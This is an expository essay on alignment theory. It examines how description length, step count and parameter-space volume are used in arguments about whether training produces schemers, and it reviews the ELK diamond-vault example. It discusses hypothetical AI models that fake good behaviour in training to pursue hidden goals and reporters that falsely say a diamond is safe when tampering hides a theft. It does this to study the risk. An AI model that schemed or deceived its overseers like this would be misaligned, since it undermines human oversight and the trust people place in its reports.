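# Simplicity, speed and volume in arguments about which goals training selects

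## Three meanings of a "cheap" goal

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by gradient descent, in which they score its outputs, calculate which small change to each weight would raise the score, make those changes and repeat, sometimes more than a million times. If the network ends up with anything like a goal, nobody wrote that goal down. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people mean them to pursue, therefore needs a way to predict which goals training will produce. Much of the field's theoretical writing relies on the idea that, of all the goals that would earn a high score, training tends to produce the "cheapest".

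In these arguments, "cheap" and the more common word "simple" have each meant several things. Some writers mean that a goal takes few bits to write down, others that a model needs little computation to act on it, and others that a large share of the network's possible weight settings would produce it. These measures can rank two goals differently, and some of the best-known arguments about whether AI systems will deceive their developers use more than one of them.

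### Why the training data leave the goal open

Most of these arguments concern schemers, which Carlsmith (2023) examines at length in *Scheming AIs*. A schemer performs well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of its own, whereas an intended-goal model performs well because it pursues what its trainers meant it to pursue. Suppose the trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins. One model collects coins because it wants coins. Another wants as many paperclips as possible over all future time; it understands that it is in training, and it collects coins so that the trainers will keep and deploy it. Both collect the same coins and earn the same reward, but they may act very differently after deployment, which is why *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* separates a model's motives from its behaviour in training.

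In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argues that because the two models behave the same way in training, predicting which one will emerge requires looking at inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training process favour one solution over another when both fit the data. He gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. If the colours are then swapped, the network has to classify the shapes by either colour or form. Both rules fit the training data, but Hubinger reports that networks always go by colour.

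The bias can be proved in one small case. When a linear model has at least as many weights as data points, gradient descent from a suitable starting point ends on the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest norm (roughly, the smallest overall size). *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts this result. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, with input (1, 1) and correct answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights together and stops at (1, 1). On the new input (1, 0), the trained model predicts 1, while the other two would predict 2 and 5. All three fit the training example equally well, so the choice between them came from gradient descent and its starting point. Gradient descent minimised the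 size of the weights, not the length of the formula or the work of evaluating it, and (2, 0) does at least as well as (1, 1) on both of those.

Hubinger's case of two models with exactly equal scores is an idealisation, which assumes training so varied that every successful model fully understands what the trainers want. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that real rewards have flaws, so a model that disobeys its instructions can sometimes earn more than one that follows them. The scores then differ, and the reward works against the intended goal. Carlsmith suggests that a "cheaper" goal might also raise the score, because it leaves more of the network free for other work. "Training favours cheap goals" can therefore be a claim about ties or a claim about scores, and evidence for one need not support the other. Where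 motives do tie, Mallen and Shlegeris attribute the outcome to what they call implicit priors, and they list simplicity, the number of goals of a type, and speed separately.

### Length, steps and volume

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a stated language, that does what the network does. A bit is one yes-or-no choice. In the programming language Python, `sorted(x)` puts a list in order using nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits a character. In a language with no built-in sorting, the same job takes many lines. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no fact about which models are simple holds across encodings. The standard reply is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a fixed translator program, so the shortest program lengths in two languages never differ by more than a constant. Carlsmith doubts that one can always ignore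 the constant, and he is right to, because if two goals differ by fifty bits and the translator takes a thousand, the reply does not establish which goal is shorter.

Step count is the number of operations a model performs to produce an output. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order. But a machine that can do many additions at once can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, so that the longest chain of additions in which each needs the previous result is only ten. "Fast" could therefore refer to any of several quantities that *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* distinguishes: the steps a network would take if someone rewrote it as a step-by-step machine, the number of gates it would need as a circuit, and the depth of that circuit.

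A shorter program often takes more steps. Suppose a model has to give the smallest prime factor of any whole number below 2²⁰, which is a little over a million. A short program can search for it by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on, up to the number's square root, until one divides the number. If none does, the number is prime and is itself the answer. This program fits in under 100 characters, or 800 bits, and performs at most 1,022 divisions. The model could instead use a lookup table with an entry for every number. At twenty bits an entry, the table takes up more than twenty million bits, but the model finds any answer in a single lookup. A process that favours short programs would produce the search, while one that favours few steps would produce the table.

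This example also shows that "does what the network does" is ambiguous. The search and the table give the same answers, so if the phrase means only that, they have the same description length, because the short program can stand in for either. Their lengths differ only if the phrase means following the same procedure. Carlsmith uses this stricter reading when he defines "re-writing simplicity" as the length of the code needed to write out the algorithm that the weights implement. Anyone comparing two models that behave identically in training has to specify which reading they are using.

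Parameter-space volume is the share of possible weight settings, under a stated distribution, that yield a given behaviour. A function's volume therefore depends on the architecture and the distribution over weights. For example, a toy network might have two weights, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and output a × b × x. Three of the four settings make the output 0 for every input, and the fourth copies the input. If all settings are equally likely, the constant function has a volume of 3/4 and the copying function 1/4. If the network instead multiplies x by the larger of a and b, the two volumes swap. If the architecture stays the same but each weight is independently 1 with probability 0.9, the copying function has a volume of 0.81. In all three cases, the Python lines `return x` and `return 0` are eight characters each.

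A network with N two-valued weights has 2ᴺ possible settings, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, and the smallest network in their experiments has 75,958 weights. Listing every setting quickly becomes infeasible as networks grow, so researchers sample instead. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes drawing random weights, running the network on a regular grid of inputs, and inspecting the resulting function, which for two inputs makes a greyscale picture. For the usual architectures, most of the weight space holds simple functions. But volume predicts what training will produce only if gradient descent lands in regions roughly in proportion to their size. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think the strictest form of this proportionality claim is probably false. They defend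 a weaker form, in which proportionality holds between separate low-loss regions but not within them.

Scherlis and Belrose's paper also shows how easily a volume can be mistaken for a description length. Minus the base-2 logarithm of a volume is a number of bits, so a volume of 1/1,024 becomes 10 bits. The paper estimates a local volume, the size of the region around one trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, it puts the chance of hitting that region with a random draw at one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. Scherlis and Belrose interpret such a figure as a description length, which is justified because a sender and a receiver who share the architecture and the starting distribution could build a code on it. But the architecture and the distribution then serve as the language,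 and the description length depends on them. In the toy network, changing the distribution reduced the figure for the copying function from 2 bits to 0.3 without making any program shorter.

Pythia allows a rough comparison between volume and program length. A program that lists its 31 million weights at 32 bits each is about one billion bits long, so the shortest program cannot be much longer than that, yet the volume estimate gives 1.2 billion bits. (The estimator tends to understate volumes, so the true figure may be lower.) Carlsmith uses the term "trivial simplicity" for calling something simple merely because it starts out probable. If "simple" means only "highly probable", then simple things are probable by definition.

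Another usage does not fit neatly into these three meanings. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a "simpler" strategy is one that uses fewer effective parameters, and Carlsmith often uses a similar notion, which he calls parameter simplicity. The number of weights that a behaviour uses resembles a description length, with the network's own weights as the language. It is also related to volume, because a weight that the behaviour does not use can take any value. But it is a separate quantity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter but, by the standard measure, unlimited capacity for fitting data.

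### What there is to count

Some arguments rely on counting models rather than measuring anything about them. The reasoning is that training will probably produce a certain type of model because there are more models of that type. The conclusion therefore depends on what counts as one model.

A function is a complete pairing of inputs with outputs. A program is a set of instructions that computes a function, and a parameterization is one particular setting of the network's weights. The toy network has two functions and four parameterizations, and copying accounts for half of the functions but a quarter of the parameterizations. Counting programs gives no such fraction, because infinitely many programs copy the input, such as `return x`, `return x + 0` and `return x + 0 + 0`. Getting a fraction requires weighting the programs first, by length for instance, and the result depends largely on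 the weighting chosen.

In real networks, very many parameterizations compute the same function. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) gives the example of multiplying one weight matrix by a positive number c and dividing the next by c. The model behaves exactly as before, so each value of c gives a different parameterization of the same function. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) accounts for this overlap by using P(f) for the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f, which is the same as the volume of f.

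A schemer might want paperclips, staples or happiness, and the list of such goals has no natural end. Carlsmith concedes in a note that the space of goals is poorly defined and seems to need a measure rather than a count, whereas the number of weight settings on an actual computer is finite. We can't tell from a list of goals how many weight settings go with each one.

The word "step" also has two meanings here. Step count is the amount of work a model does each time it runs. The training path is the sequence of changes that gradient descent makes to the weights to reach the final model, and people count those in steps too. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to overcome the odds. Those are training steps, which don't measure how fast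 the finished model runs. The two counts can easily differ. In Hubinger's talk, a small change turns a model that wants gold coins now into one that wants gold coins for ever, and the new model has to do extra reasoning on every run. A network that memorised the table of prime factors would be quick to run, but training might have to make very many changes to store a million entries.

### Equivocation, and a test for it

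To equivocate is to use one word in two senses in the course of an argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow when it does not. Sterkenburg and colleagues diagnose something close to it in explanations of why neural networks generalise, that is, why they do well on new data. Classical learning theory has theorems which connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to good generalisation. Newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of an individual model, for which the three philosophers know of no comparable theorem, and the shared word makes the appeal look like the same old principle. Their subject is prediction and not goals, but the same slip is available to anyone who writes about cheap goals. Here is a deliberately crude argument, which nobody has put forward in this form:

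1. Training tends to produce simple solutions. (Experimenters drew random weights and found that most settings compute simple functions.)
2. "Make paperclips" is a simpler goal than "do what your trainers meant".
3. So training will tend to produce the goal of making paperclips.

We can test the argument by labelling the measure used at each step and checking whether the step still holds when the measure stays the same throughout. The evidence for line 1 concerns volume, but line 2 compares the lengths of two descriptions. If the measure is volume, line 2 must mean that more weight settings yield a paperclip-maker, and a short English phrase is no evidence of that. If the measure is description length, line 1 must mean that training favours short programs. The random draws support this only if short programs also fill large volumes and gradient descent tends to find solutions with large volumes.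 Line 3 doesn't follow on either reading without a further premise.

An argument can have a true conclusion even if one of its steps fails. Theorems link some of these measures under stated conditions, and in some experiments two of them rise and fall together. Either kind of result might fix the argument, but it would then be an added premise, and would need evidence that it holds for goals in a trained network.

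## When a short description implies a large volume

The simplest link between description length and volume comes from counting programs with unused bits. Suppose a machine takes programs as 100-bit strings and stops reading once it has a complete program. If 30 bits are enough to compute a function f, the other 70 can be anything, so at least 2⁷⁰ strings compute f. If a function g needs 80 bits, only 20 are left over, so 2²⁰ strings begin with its shortest program. A string chosen by coin tosses is therefore 2⁵⁰ times (roughly a million billion times) as likely to begin with the 30-bit program for f as with the 80-bit program for g.

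In general, if a function's shortest program has K bits, about 2^(L−K) of the 2^L strings of length L implement it. Its share is therefore about 2^(−K), whatever L is. This calculation gives every string the same chance. Bushnaq (2025) points out in *From SLT to AIT* that the preference for short programs comes from the unused bits alone.

This advantage applies only when comparing individual functions. There can be up to 2⁵⁰ times as many functions that need 80 bits as functions that need 30, which is enough to cancel the advantage. The coin-tosser is far more likely to hit a particular 30-bit function than a particular 80-bit one, but may be no more likely to hit any of the 30-bit functions than any of the 80-bit ones.

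The argument also depends on the padding being unrestricted, which varies by language. If a language permits only blank space at the end as padding, each program has exactly one padded copy of any greater length, so f and g tie at one copy each. *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (2025) covers the cases in between. If the number of ways to fill d spare bits grows like μ^d, for some μ between 1 and 2, each extra bit of program length divides a program's weight by μ. Only completely unrestricted padding gives the full factor of 2. With μ at 1.5, the advantage of f over g shrinks from a million billion to about 640 million. The hard part of applying this argument to a neural network is determining whether its weights contain anything like unrestricted padding.

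### A ceiling without a floor

The bound usually cited for networks goes back to the mathematician Leonid Levin. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applied it to randomly drawn weights. Let P(f) be the volume of a function f, and let K(f) be the length of its shortest program in some fixed language. Then P(f) is at most 2^(−K(f)+c). The constant c depends on the architecture and the distribution over weights, but not on f.

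The proof of the bound uses a program that contains the architecture and the distribution. The program computes the volume of every function and assigns each function a codeword, with shorter codewords for larger volumes, much as Morse code gives the most common letter a single dot. The codeword for f takes about −log₂ P(f) bits. The program and the codeword together specify f, so the shortest program for f cannot be much longer than the two combined. Rearranging that inequality gives the bound.

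The result puts an upper bound on volume. It lets us infer that a function with a large volume has a short description, but arguments about goals usually need the reverse inference. For example, seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions that turn them into one yes-or-no output. A process that picks among these functions with equal chances gives each a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, including the function that always outputs "no". That function has a very short program, so its upper bound is high, but its actual probability is tiny. The process therefore satisfies the bound without favoring simple functions.

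*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) acknowledges that the upper bound does not force a system to be biased. It adds a statistical result that the functions random draws typically produce should have probabilities fairly close to the bound. A particular simple function can still have a probability far below its bound, and someone who argues that a particular goal is likely because it is short needs to rule that out.

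### When "simple" only means "likely"

Carlsmith has a more basic objection to the bound. The proof uses a code designed to give large volumes short codewords. The same construction works for any distribution over weights, so it is hard to see what we learn from it about any particular one. This is an example of his "trivial simplicity." He calls the result, as one summary presents it, "fairly vacuous," but notes that one of the researchers behind the network experiments considers it non-trivial.

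Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recall in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that every probability distribution defines a code in which an outcome of probability Q takes about −log₂ Q bits, and that no code does better on average by more than a bit. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) conclude that any prior can count as a bias towards simplicity, because the outcomes it makes most probable have the shortest descriptions in its own code. They add that "simplicity" then looks like a catch-all term for whatever we happen to prefer.

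For example, a designer could build a system that produces one particular random-looking table of 128 outputs half the time. That table takes one bit to describe in the system's own code, but still about 128 bits in an ordinary programming language. The Levin-style bound still holds because the constant c has to cover a description of the system, which now includes the table. So the bound is informative only when the architecture and the distribution take far fewer bits to describe than the functions being compared. A standard architecture takes perhaps a few pages of code, so a function that needs a million bits must have a minute volume under it.

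For small functions, c is so large that the ceiling rules out nothing. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 outputs, so 128 bits are enough to list them. That is only sixteen characters of Python, and specifying a neural network and a distribution over its weights takes more than that. The ceiling for every such function is therefore above 1.

This makes experiments on such functions more interesting, since no theorem guaranteed the outcome. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, drew 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer network with seven yes-or-no inputs. They wrote each resulting function as a string of 128 outputs and scored it with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is lower for strings with more repeated patterns that a compression program could exploit. Although the measure does not depend on the network, a function's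 probability still fell roughly exponentially as its score rose. The fall became gentler when they widened the distribution of starting weights, which could not have happened if "simple" meant "likely" by definition. The link between volume and simplicity can therefore be stronger in some networks than in others.

Carlsmith finds these tests more substantive than the theorem, and they answer the charge of triviality. They don't establish a link with shortest programs, because a Lempel-Ziv measure can score a string as close to random even when a short program generates it, as with the binary digits of π. The tests also leave a difference between how probable one simple function is and how probable simple functions are as a class. With the narrower starting weights, the total probability was nearly the same at each level of complexity, because more complicated functions were individually less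 probable but more numerous. With the widest starting weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but a random draw usually gave a complicated one.

### Bushnaq's bounds

Bushnaq, writing at the AI company Goodfire, starts with Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that averages the forecasts of all programs and shifts weight towards those that have forecast well. His version predicts a series of yes-or-no labels, each from some input. It begins by giving equal weight to every program of a fixed length, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. He scores errors in bits. A predictor that gave probability p to the actual label loses log₂(1/p) bits, so it loses one bit for a coin-toss guess and almost nothing for a confident correct forecast.

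The probability that the whole ensemble gives to a run of labels is an average over its programs. Removing the contributions of all programs except the copies of one good one can only lower that average. By the unused-bits argument, those copies start with at least 2^(−K) of the weight, where K is the length of the good program, so the ensemble's probability is at least 2^(−K) times the good program's. Taking logarithms turns that factor into K bits, so the ensemble's total expected error is at most the good program's error plus K. If some 30-bit program forecasts perfectly, the ensemble loses at most 30 bits in total, however many labels there are.

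Nobody can compute this average in full, because some programs never finish. Bushnaq therefore limits the machine to a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, and halts any program that exceeds either limit. The process that generates the labels may not fit within these limits, but the same guarantee holds for any program that does. The capped ensemble's loss exceeds that program's loss by at most the program's length on the capped machine.

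He then repeats the derivation with a network's weights in place of programs. The learner starts with a uniform distribution over a box of possible weight settings and updates by Bayes' rule. Pick any setting w* that predicts well. Collect all the settings whose outputs agree with those of w* to within a tolerance ε, measured in bits, on every possible input. Let C be minus the base-2 logarithm of that region's share of the box. The learner's total expected error over N labels is then at most

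C + Nε + (the error of w* itself).

Log-volume now replaces program length. A good predictor whose region fills 2⁻³⁰ of the box counts as 30 bits, as a 30-bit program did, plus the slack from the tolerance. The tolerance is needed because weights are real numbers, and specifying one exactly could take infinitely many bits.

Most results about how networks generalise assume that later inputs come from the same source as the training data. Bushnaq's bound makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, which matters for alignment because the bound still holds when a model moves from training to quite different conditions. However, it limits only the total error, not when the error occurs, so a learner limited to 30 bits of error may incur nearly all of them after the change.

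The bound is also a theorem about a Bayesian learner, which considers the whole box of weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows one path through it. In *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, a published discussion of the same research programme, one contributor objects that conditioning the starting distribution on data is typically a completely different algorithm from learning by local steps. Applying the bound to a network in practice requires the extra premise that gradient descent lands in regions roughly in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose defended only a weak version of this premise.

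### The two conjectures

The two bounds have the same form, but they do not connect program length with log-volume. The first concerns short programs and the second concerns large regions of weight space, and a function could in principle have one without the other. Bushnaq offers two conjectures, stated in terms of prediction error, that would connect them. Each is based on the idea that translating between programs and network weights adds a fixed overhead.

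Under the first conjecture, a learner that uses programs does about as well as one that uses a network, with a penalty equal to the length of a program that describes the network's architecture. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can simulate any network to any desired precision, so anything that takes few bits to specify in weight space should also have a short program. This implication runs in the same direction as the Levin-style bound.

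The second conjecture is that a network learner would do about as well as a learner over programs, with a fixed overhead for building the computer inside the network. Functions with short programs would then take up correspondingly large regions of weight space, which is what the arguments about goals need. Bushnaq thinks the conjecture is generally false. His derivation counts any family of functions with adjustable numbers as a "network", including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform distribution over polynomial coefficients behaves much like one over programs.

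That leaves networks that can run programs, such as transformers (the architecture behind current language models) when they write out intermediate steps and read them back. An earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, attempted to prove the equivalence for these and for recurrent networks, but it now carries a notice that it contains many mistakes. Bushnaq also once thought that the ability to simulate a computer would be enough, but so far it has not been, because of the padding.

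In a string of bits, the bits after the end of the program can take any value, but a network's spare weights have to be kept from interfering with its computation. Suppose each bit of the program sits in one artificial neuron, so a short program leaves many neurons spare. In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq describes how to silence a spare neuron by giving it a strongly negative bias, a number added to its input that helps determine whether it fires. The bias is then restricted, but the neuron's other weights can take almost any value small enough not to overcome it. If, say, half of the possible biases kept a neuron silent, every spare neuron would halve the volume. Seventy spare neurons would then reduce the volume by a factor of 2^70, whereas the 70 spare bits on the tape don't reduce it at all. The shortest programs would lose the most volume this way because they leave the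 most neurons to silence.

Each time Bushnaq attempted the proof, he got a factor greater than 1 in front of the program length. Such a factor could make comparisons between functions unreliable. Suppose it were 2, and ignore the constants. A function with a 50-bit program could then have a negative log-volume anywhere between 50 and 100 bits, and one with an 80-bit program anywhere between 80 and 160. The function with the longer program might well have the larger volume. A function would be sure to have the larger volume only if its program were less than half as long as the other's.

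In recent work, Ebtekar and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether weight space favours short programs in general. They cite a theorem that, in wide networks, disproportionately large regions of weight space correspond to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. A narrow network is something like a short program, as they say, but not the same thing, so the theorem does not settle the conjecture.

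*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies transformers that apply the same layers in a loop and store each weight at a fixed precision. It proves that the smallest total size of weights that can compute a function approaches K/log₂ K, in units set by the precision, as K grows. Here K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. When K is 1,024 bits, the formula gives about 102. The logarithm arises because a non-zero weight carries information mainly through its position, and specifying a position takes more bits in a larger network.

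So among these networks, the smallest weights correspond to the shortest programs. This does not show that training finds short programs. Gradient descent provably finds the smallest weights that fit the data in the previous section's linear model, but that result does not cover looped transformers. Musat's theorem describes the best possible solution and does not establish whether training reaches it.

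A function can have one very economical parameterization and still occupy little of parameter space. Musat looked for a result about volume and found only partial negative results, which concern a growing network whose weights are each drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small weights goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost all of the networks drawn never output anything. Bushnaq's bound assumes uniform draws from a box, which fall under the first case. Musat leaves open whether draws in that case give a sensible distribution over programs.

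### Compression and the local learning coefficient

Bushnaq's volume depends on a tolerance that he does not fix. In singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, the learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. For a small tolerance ε, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The local learning coefficient applies the same idea to the neighbourhood of one particular solution. A low value means that the volume shrinks slowly, so the solution's weights can be quite imprecise without raising the loss much.

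Suppose a model with one weight w outputs (1 − w³)x², so it computes x² at w = 0 and the constant 0 at w = 1. The loss is the squared difference between the target coefficient of x² and the model's coefficient. If the loss can be at most one in a million, any w between −0.1 and 0.1 is close enough to x², an interval 0.2 wide. For the constant 0, w has to be within about 0.00033 of 1, an interval about 300 times narrower. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the widths shrink like ε^(1/6) and ε^(1/2), so the local learning coefficients are 1/6 and 1/2. In well-behaved models the learning coefficient is half the number of weights, so 1/2 is the ordinary value for a single weight. This is why people read the learning coefficient as a count of effective parameters.

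Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this coefficient to description length. They consider a two-part message in which the sender first specifies a distribution from the model, up to some tolerance, and then sends the data in a code based on that distribution. The first part has length log(total volume / volume within the tolerance). They prove that some code of this kind has an excess length, relative to a code based on the true distribution, that grows as λ log n, where n is the number of data points, with a smaller correction in log log n and a bounded remainder. The best tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more data justify a finer specification. Each doubling of the data adds about λ bits to the excess length.

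The theorem assumes that the data points are independent draws from one source and that some setting of the weights reproduces that source exactly, and its formula holds in the limit of large n. More importantly, the network is the language of the message. Urdshals and colleagues deliberately give shorter codes to hypotheses that fill more of the parameter space, so a large volume is a short description by convention, as in trivial simplicity. They prove how the description length grows with the data and that λ governs this growth, but they don't show that functions with short programs have low coefficients.

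In the one-weight model, the prediction with the shorter description has the smaller volume. The constant 0 is the shorter program in any ordinary language, but it has the higher coefficient. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues more generally that low coefficients and simple functions have no necessary connection. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the compression paper, agreed in the comments that one can build models where the two don't go together. He replied that the coefficient is meant to measure how much it takes to refine an almost correct setting within a given model, not program length. Both expected simple functions to have low coefficients in actual neural networks, though neither had a proof. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) also treats program length and the coefficient as separate notions of simplicity.

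Urdshals and colleagues also ran a test whose result did not follow from their definitions. They took models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion weights, and compressed them at many points in training until the loss had risen by a set amount. One method was to store each weight with fewer bits. Models with higher estimated coefficients tended to compress less, and for that method the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates track how much of the network a solution uses. However, the compressed model is still a file of weights, and a much shorter program might do the same thing.

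The coefficient has another limitation for goals. It depends on average loss over the training distribution, whereas Bushnaq's volume requires agreement on every possible input. Bushnaq describes the stricter requirement as the tradeoff for covering inputs unlike those in training. A schemer and an intended-goal model that behave identically in training both belong to the set of settings with low training loss, so the volume of that set doesn't show which of them is more common.

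### Time as a cap

These arguments mostly ignore speed. The K in the Levin-style bound doesn't depend on running time. The coding program in the bound's proof must go through every possible setting of the weights to add up the volumes, but the time this takes doesn't make the program longer. Ebtekar and colleagues explicitly set aside time and memory. Only Bushnaq's capped machine limits the number of steps.

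Suppose the cap is a million steps. One program has 30 bits and takes 900,000 steps, and another has 40 bits and takes ten. Both finish, so both count in full, and the slow one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many copies because it is 10 bits shorter. With a cap of 800,000 steps, the slow program would not finish. The cap determines which programs count, and among those, only length affects the weight.

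A speed prior instead gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. One common form, also named after Levin, divides a program's weight by the number of steps it takes. The fast program then has about 88 times the weight of the slow one, which reverses their order. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) computes both length-only and time-penalised weights over the same set of small programs, and treats the choice between them as something to state for each test. The theorems about volume do not determine how many steps should count as much as one bit.

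A time cap also limits how freely one can switch between languages. Bushnaq shows that moving a program from one capped machine to another adds only a fixed number of bits, but the second machine must allow more time. A program that took t steps on the first may need some multiple of t log₂ t on the second. For a million steps, the logarithm alone is a factor of about 20. If both machines have the same cap, a short program may finish within it on one but not on the other.

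An ordinary network has a built-in cap of this sort because it passes each input through a fixed number of layers. A function that needs more sequential steps than the layers provide has no volume in the network's parameter space, even if its program is very short. Among functions that do fit, the cap doesn't favour faster ones over slower ones, so it isn't evidence that training favours models that compute less.

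## Eliciting latent knowledge: reporting what the model knows or simulating a human

The results on volume and program length compare functions as if a network had to compute each one from scratch. But a large trained network has already learned much about the world, and a solution that reuses this knowledge may need very little beyond what the network already computes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through an early example for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, a solution that reuses the network's knowledge competes with one that imitates the people who labelled the training data.

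"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to a human. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A predictor that gets the footage right in these cases must represent the swap or the tampering somewhere, even though its output shows only a safe-looking diamond. This information is the "latent knowledge" of the title.

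To find out what the predictor knows, the trainers add a second output to the network, called the reporter. It reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can label the answers only in situations they understand, but the trainers hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in situations that would fool people.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's world model into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator checks those points for the diamond. The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator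 answers that it is safe. In training, the two agree wherever the human labels are right. The simulator would also copy any mistakes in the labels, which would give it an advantage, so Christiano and colleagues mostly assume there are none.

AI assistants could help labellers understand more complicated tampering, but a simulator of the assisted labellers would fit the new labels as well as a translator would. "Eliciting latent knowledge" therefore turns to regularizers, which penalize something other than the reporter's answers. For each one, Christiano and colleagues try to describe a possible situation in which it would fail. Their counterexamples show that a penalty can't guarantee a translator, which is a much weaker result than showing that training will usually produce a simulator.

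### Counting bits

The first proposal is to penalise complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans understand the world, but a translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. If all the questions are about diamonds, the translator needs little more than a definition of "diamond" in the predictor's terms, so it looks shorter than the simulator.

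The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the translator may keep getting longer, but the simulator doesn't, because its length depends on the human model. Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only the total number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The translator needs the exact cell pattern for each object, while the simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave. Listing an object that fills a 100-by-100 block cell by cell could take 10,000 bits, but the rule "moves diagonally at speed 1" is equally short for an object of any size.

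This calculation assumes that the translator has to list the pattern. The shortest program might instead search for a pattern that moves in the right way, which would take few bits but a great many steps. The report's appendix describes a similar idea. The reporter treats "diamond" as whatever rare arrangement of quarks is hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle, and a search fills in the rest. It is hard to keep this search from returning the human simulator, which also meets human expectations about diamonds.

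The argument for this penalty is about description length, but the sample code penalises the sum of the reporter's squared weights. The report also suggests early stopping, which limits the number of training updates. Christiano and colleagues expect the same counterexample to defeat essentially all such penalties. They may be right, but the Game of Life calculation covers only the length of a list of cells. Musat's theorem connects small weights with short programs for one kind of looped transformer, and the report does not extend that connection to reporters.

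### Counting steps

A penalty on computation time seems to favour the translator more strongly, because the simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator might just look up the answer. But the predictor's size is a problem here too. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to check a large share of them, while the simulator's workload may not grow at all as the predictor gets larger.

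The simulator's workload stays fixed only if the human model is easy to reason with. Exact reasoning about the world can be impossibly slow, as when someone sees an encrypted message and tries to infer the original text. The translator can reuse whatever inference the predictor has already managed. But this saves time in training only if the training questions are hard for the simulator and the translator gets them right, and an encrypted message may well be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the previous ones, and leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could make translation faster.

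This penalty counts only the reporter's own steps, not the predictor's. Another proposal also counts all the computation that produced the values the reporter reads. Suppose the predictor needs 1,000 steps to establish that a thief takes the diamond, and 5,000 to compute the final footage. The translator can answer after 1,000 steps, but the simulator needs the footage, so it can't answer until after 5,000.

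In the counterexample, a thief hacks the camera before stealing the diamond. By step 600, say, the predictor's calculations might already establish that no human will notice a theft, but not whether one will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either what is true or what the human will believe is then faster than an honest one. If that shortcut ever saves time on the training data, the speed penalty favors it, and the reporter will report that the diamond is safe when a hacked camera hides its theft.

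Christiano and colleagues also propose checking a reporter's answers across many inputs, partly in the hope of making dishonesty slow. Suppose that some action makes camera tampering 49% likely, though people think it harmless, and that the diamond has a 1% chance of really being safe. The footage will show a safe diamond about half the time. A human who sees that footage considers tampering and real safety equally likely, so the simulator gives each a probability of about 25% but almost never reports both together. This is suspicious, because independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports 49% and 1%, which doesn't show this pattern.

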